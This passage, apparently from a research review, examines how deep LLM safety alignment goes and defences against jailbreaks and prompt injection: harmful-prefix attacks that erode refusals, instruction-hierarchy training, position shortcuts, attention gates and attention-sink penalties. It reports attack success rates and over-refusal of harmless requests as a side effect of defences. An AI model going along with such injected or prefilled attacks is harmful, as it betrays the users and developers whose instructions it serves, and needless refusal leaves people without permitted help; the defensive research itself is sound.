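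After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples, the Llama model gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time, compared with 4.6% with the constraint. Harmless data can weaken safety too. Fine-tuning on chat summaries raised the rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, but only to 3.2% with the constraint. The constraint made the summaries slightly worse and had a larger effect on school mathematics, where it lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

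Strong constraints on only five tokens preserved most of the model's refusals, which is good evidence that its safety depended on those tokens. Both remedies were tested on models that are old and small by current standards.

### How deep alignment goes in later work

Later training methods have extended the effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies at each position up to 128. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with a staged one. The staged method also made models more resistant to attacks that supply the start of a reply.

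Models still often fail to refuse after much longer harmful beginnings. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models on replies that already contained dozens to thousands of harmful tokens. After 25 such tokens, the refusal rates of several models, including gpt-oss, fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 lasted longer, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained to refuse partway through a reply still did so in 47 to 61% of cases after 500 tokens, while the original almost never did. The researchers detected refusals by looking for stock phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a model that stopped producing harmful content without using one.

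They also found a way to bring refusals back. Every 100 tokens, their program makes a temporary copy of the unfinished reply, inserts the assistant header again and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program stops the reply and shows the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the original reply continue. This restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens.

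The header works in the middle of a reply, thousands of tokens from the start of the context. The start of an assistant turn therefore seems to trigger the refusal, because that is where models were trained to refuse. Unlike the BOS token, an inserted header can also attend to everything before it. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the header's vector, and it distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. The vector of the last ordinary token was much less informative. The model evidently had the information needed to recognise a harmful reply, but this didn't lead it to refuse while it was generating the reply.

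### Ranking messages by source

Besides refusing dangerous requests, a developer may want a chatbot to keep a password secret, whatever a user writes, or to resist prompt injection, such as commands hidden in a web page. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed training models to rank instructions by source, with system messages highest, then user messages, then text from tools such as web searches. In principle, an instruction's priority then no longer depends on where it is in the context.

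A model that ignored everything below the system message would be useless, so the training covers both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" across messages of different rank and trained the model to answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if that was impossible.

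Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking improved its robustness by up to 63% on the main tests. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Describing the ranking in the system message without this training worked much less well. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks.

OpenAI has since applied a more demanding version of this training to a newer model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use four ranks, with developer messages between system and user messages. They state the rule in terms of the set of acceptable replies, *B*, which each message can narrow:

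$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if this leaves at least one reply} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *C*ᵢ is the set of replies that the message of rank *i* allows. If the system message requires a reply without emojis and the user asks for Spanish, the model should write in Spanish without emojis. If the user demands an emoji, no reply can satisfy both messages, so under this rule the system message wins regardless of its position.

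During training, another model wrote lower-ranked messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranked instruction, and short programs checked whether it did. The tasks were easy apart from the conflicting instructions, and some penalised needless refusals.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to human attackers who adapted to the model | 63.8% | 88.2% |
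| Unsafe replies with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Preferred to OpenAI's o1 in ordinary chat | 71% | 66% |

Scores in science and mathematics barely changed, so the clearest drawback was in ordinary chat. Training had no effect on how the model handled conflicts between system and developer messages, even though the same rule covers them.

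Other 2026 work varies the number of ranks and the source of the training data. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and penalises more severe violations more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a program for each to produce the preferred and rejected answers.

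### Position as a substitute for rank

In most training data the system message comes first, so a model could learn to obey early text instead of text marked as a system message. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, looked for such shortcuts. They fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on data built according to Wallace's method, then tested it with a sentence cancelling the system prompt's restrictions. A model that ranks messages by source should ignore this sentence in the user's message and accept it in the system prompt. The fine-tuned model refused the request 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively. The training had apparently taught it to recognise a suspicious sentence regardless of its source.

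To rule out memorised attacks, Wang and colleagues next trained Llama 3 8B on harmless examples in which the user's text could be read as either an instruction or material to work on. In one test, the model had to check whether the user's message contained a password while ignoring any commands in it. The model succeeded every time when the task came first in the system prompt. Adding a few general sentences before the task, such as a reminder that the model is an AI assistant, cut its success rate below 50%. Adding the same kind of sentence after the task lowered it much less.

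The extra sentences change both the content and the distance from the start. Wang and colleagues tested distance separately by inserting blank tokens, and then by changing only the position numbers the model uses for its encoding. Both changes gradually weakened the instruction's effect, so distance from the start had an effect of its own.

With rotary encoding, the model needs a reference point to tell how far the instruction is from the start. The BOS token could provide one, as Ruscio's experiments suggest, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the sink was involved. Their remedy leaves a gap in the position numbers between the system prompt and the user's message. The gap marks the boundary wherever it falls, and they report that it substantially improved the model's ability to tell the two apart.

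A model trained to give some messages priority over others can still use a message's position to determine its priority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to give system messages the highest priority. They placed identical passages at the same positions inside the markers for each type of message, then trained a probe to identify the surrounding markers from the model's internal vectors. Next, they removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the messages and inserted a correctly marked system prompt at token 100.

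The probe classified the unmarked text at the start as system text with almost complete confidence, and its confidence fell steadily with position. At the real system prompt, its average confidence was only 5%. Ye and colleagues conclude that, in this model, position affects whether text registers as a system message more than the markers do.

A probe shows what information is present in the vectors, but the model may not use that information. Ye and colleagues therefore gave the model 160 prompts in which the system and user instructions conflicted, and used the probe's output to predict which instruction the model would follow. Given one prompt where the model followed the user and one where it followed the system, their prediction ranked the two correctly 74% of the time, compared with 59% for a prediction based on the number of tokens. This shows only a correlation between the probe's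 output and the model's behavior. A stronger test would be to change the vectors and observe what the model does.

### Gates between trusted and untrusted text

Position matters less if the program that runs the model tells every attention head which tokens it can trust. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, assign each token to one of three channels. System messages, user messages and the model's own replies are trusted, tool outputs are untrusted, and the BOS token and other control tokens form a template channel. Each head has a learned gate *g*, a number between 0 and 1, for every pair of channels. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the ordinary attention score and *c*ᵢ is the channel of token *i*, the attention weight becomes

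$$a_{ij} = \frac{g_{c_i c_j}\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} g_{c_i c_m}\exp(s_{im})}$$

Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to the user's request, 50% to a web page and 20% to the BOS token. With gates of 1, 0.1 and 0.9 for the three channels, the shares become 57%, 9% and 34%. Some of the weight taken from the web page goes to the BOS token, which acts as an attention sink and adds little to the residual stream. GPT-OSS-20B has a learned sink term in the softmax denominator, and that term gets its own gates.

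In Llama 3.3 70B, the gates have only 46,080 parameters, and training changes nothing else in the model. Shilov and colleagues trained them on pairs of replies, one that followed the user and one that followed a command planted in untrusted text. They compared the gates with SecAlign, which trains 349 million parameters in the same model on the same data.

| Test | Model | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
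|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the strongest learned attack | GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Success of the strongest learned attack | Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| Knowledge questions after five examples | GPT-OSS-20B | 68.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| Knowledge questions after five examples | Llama 3.3 70B | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | Llama 3.3 70B | 36.2% | 63.9% | 52.4% |
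| AgentDyn tasks completed without an attack | Llama 3.3 70B | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |

In the first two rows, another model learned to write prompt injections by trial and error. AgentDojo and AgentDyn test agents that use software tools. The gates preserved general knowledge well, but they nearly halved Llama's success on AgentDyn, so their effect on usefulness depends on the task.

An attacker with full access to the defended GPT-OSS-20B's internals could still reach a 50% success rate, though this took about three times as much computation as attacking the undefended model.

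Because only the gates changed, the experiment shows that redirecting attention caused the improvement. Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend to it more. When Shilov and colleagues switched on only the gates for that minority, GPT-OSS-20B reported 28.2% of the injections in a set of emails, compared with 11.0% without any gates. With all the gates on, the model became better at ignoring injections but reported only 3.1% of those in the emails.

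The gates can't enforce the whole instruction hierarchy because they can't prioritize the system prompt over the user's message when both are in the same channel. The experiments also tested prompt injection, not jailbreaks written by the user. The BOS token shares its channel with other control tokens, so the results don't isolate the sink's effect.

### Correcting attention as the reply begins

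*DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) presents a method that changes a model's attention and also draws on the importance of the first reply tokens. Many jailbreaks surround a harmful request with other text. Li, Jiang and Wei compared a model's attention when it refused such prompts with its attention when it complied. When it refused, some heads attended relatively more to the request itself. This comparison alone shows only a correlation, because whatever leads a model to refuse could also change its attention.

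In the intervention, a separate step finds the request within the prompt, and the selected heads give it more weight while the model writes its first five tokens. The paper's text describes multiplying the request's attention weights by 5 and rescaling all the weights to sum to 1, so a share of 10% would become 36%. The printed formula instead multiplies entries in the causal mask, which are normally zero for visible tokens, so the multiplication would change nothing.

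The average success rate across five kinds of attack fell from 46.0% to 1.2% in the chat version of Llama 2 7B and from 81.8% to 4.0% in Vicuna 13B, a model with no specific safety training. On a more varied set of jailbreaks, the rate fell less, from 18.5% to 10% in Llama 2 and from 76.5% to 26.5% in Vicuna.

The intervention clearly had a causal effect, but the choice of heads explains only part of it. One attack on Llama 3 8B succeeded 96% of the time without a defence, 22% when the researchers changed randomly chosen heads, and 4% when they changed the heads they had selected in Llama 2. Changing random heads therefore produced 74 of the 92 percentage points of improvement. Much of the benefit may come from finding the request and emphasising it, regardless of which heads are used.

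On one test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the defence also raised Llama 2's refusals from 32.0% to 66.4%, although on a harder test they fell from 92.3% to 85.7%. Some of the protection may therefore come from the model refusing more often in general. DETAM doesn't measure or change attention to the first token specifically, so its results are evidence about attention to the request, not about the sink.

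### Using sinks to limit harmful fine-tuning

The most direct link between attention sinks and safety comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*. For each head, they measured the average attention to the sink, which they define as the token that receives the most attention, usually the first. They did this for harmful requests with harmful answers and for harmful requests with refusals. The difference is what they call the head's sink divergence:

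$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

About half of the heads had a positive divergence, meaning that they gave the sink more attention when the answer was harmful. In one comparison using Llama 3 8B, the number of such heads rose from 553 to 580 out of 1,024 (54% to 57%) as the share of harmful fine-tuning data rose from zero to half. Harmful answers also became more common, but the added harmful data could have caused both changes independently.

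Liu and colleagues tried to establish a cause by switching off heads of each kind, but they contradict themselves about the result. They write in one sentence that switching off heads with a positive divergence made the model more harmful, and they write the opposite in the surrounding text. As reported, the test can't support their causal claim.

The defence adds a penalty to fine-tuning, equal to a constant times the average divergence over all heads, with negative divergences counted as zero. The table shows results when a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was school mathematics.

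| Model | Unsafe replies, ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe replies, with the penalty | Mathematics, ordinary | Mathematics, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6% | 8.9% | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3% | 8.2% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 11.3% | 90.7% | 89.7% |

These results show that adding the penalty reduces harm, but the change in the sinks may be a side effect. Computing the penalty requires harmful answers and refusals at every training step, so the model gets a signal that separates the two throughout fine-tuning. A penalty on some other difference between them might work as well. In Llama 3 8B, the penalty also reduced unsafe replies from 15.1% to 5.5% when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, so it does more than block what the model would learn from harmful examples.

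Text length could also affect the measurement. Average attention to the first token tends to be higher in shorter texts, so a difference in length between refusals and harmful answers could produce a divergence unrelated to safety. Liu and colleagues suggest that, after training, the heads are more likely to retain information related to refusal. But the first token's vector can't contain the answer that follows it, so more attention to that token would not by itself preserve this information.

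### Long replies and long conversations

The difference between the start of the context and the start of each reply matters more as a conversation grows. Instruction drift can weaken any safety policy in the system prompt. Refusals learned in training don't depend on text at the start of the context, and a new assistant header comes just before every reply. A long conversation might therefore weaken a developer's rules more than a model's basic refusals. It could still affect those refusals, since models also imitate their own earlier replies.

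Short tests can't show how large these effects are. Guo and colleagues measured a 0.7% rate of unsafe replies for a model with a safety policy in its system prompt, but this doesn't show whether the policy works as well after fifty turns. Robinette and colleagues found only a modest decline in how well Gemma 2 27B followed security and alignment instructions, but those instructions were in user messages.

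Defences can also make a model less useful in conversations of only a few turns. Shilov and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B three unrelated tasks in a row, one of which included untrusted text. The undefended model and the one with gates completed nearly all of them. The model with SecAlign completed 43% of the second tasks when the untrusted text came with them. When the text came with the first task instead, it completed 71% of the second tasks and 82% of the third, although those messages were trusted. It sometimes kept answering an earlier request or treated a new request as material for the earlier one. The test did not measure resistance to attack, but a model that loses track of legitimate instructions after one turn may also be unreliable in a longer conversation.

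Long replies raise a separate problem, because the model can get far from the header that would prompt a refusal. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on reinserted headers still caught nearly all harmful replies at 2,500 tokens. But an agent working for hours can write far more than that, and its harmful step may come long after a harmless beginning. To test safety at those lengths, researchers would need to make the same harmful request while varying the length of the reply and the length of the conversation separately.
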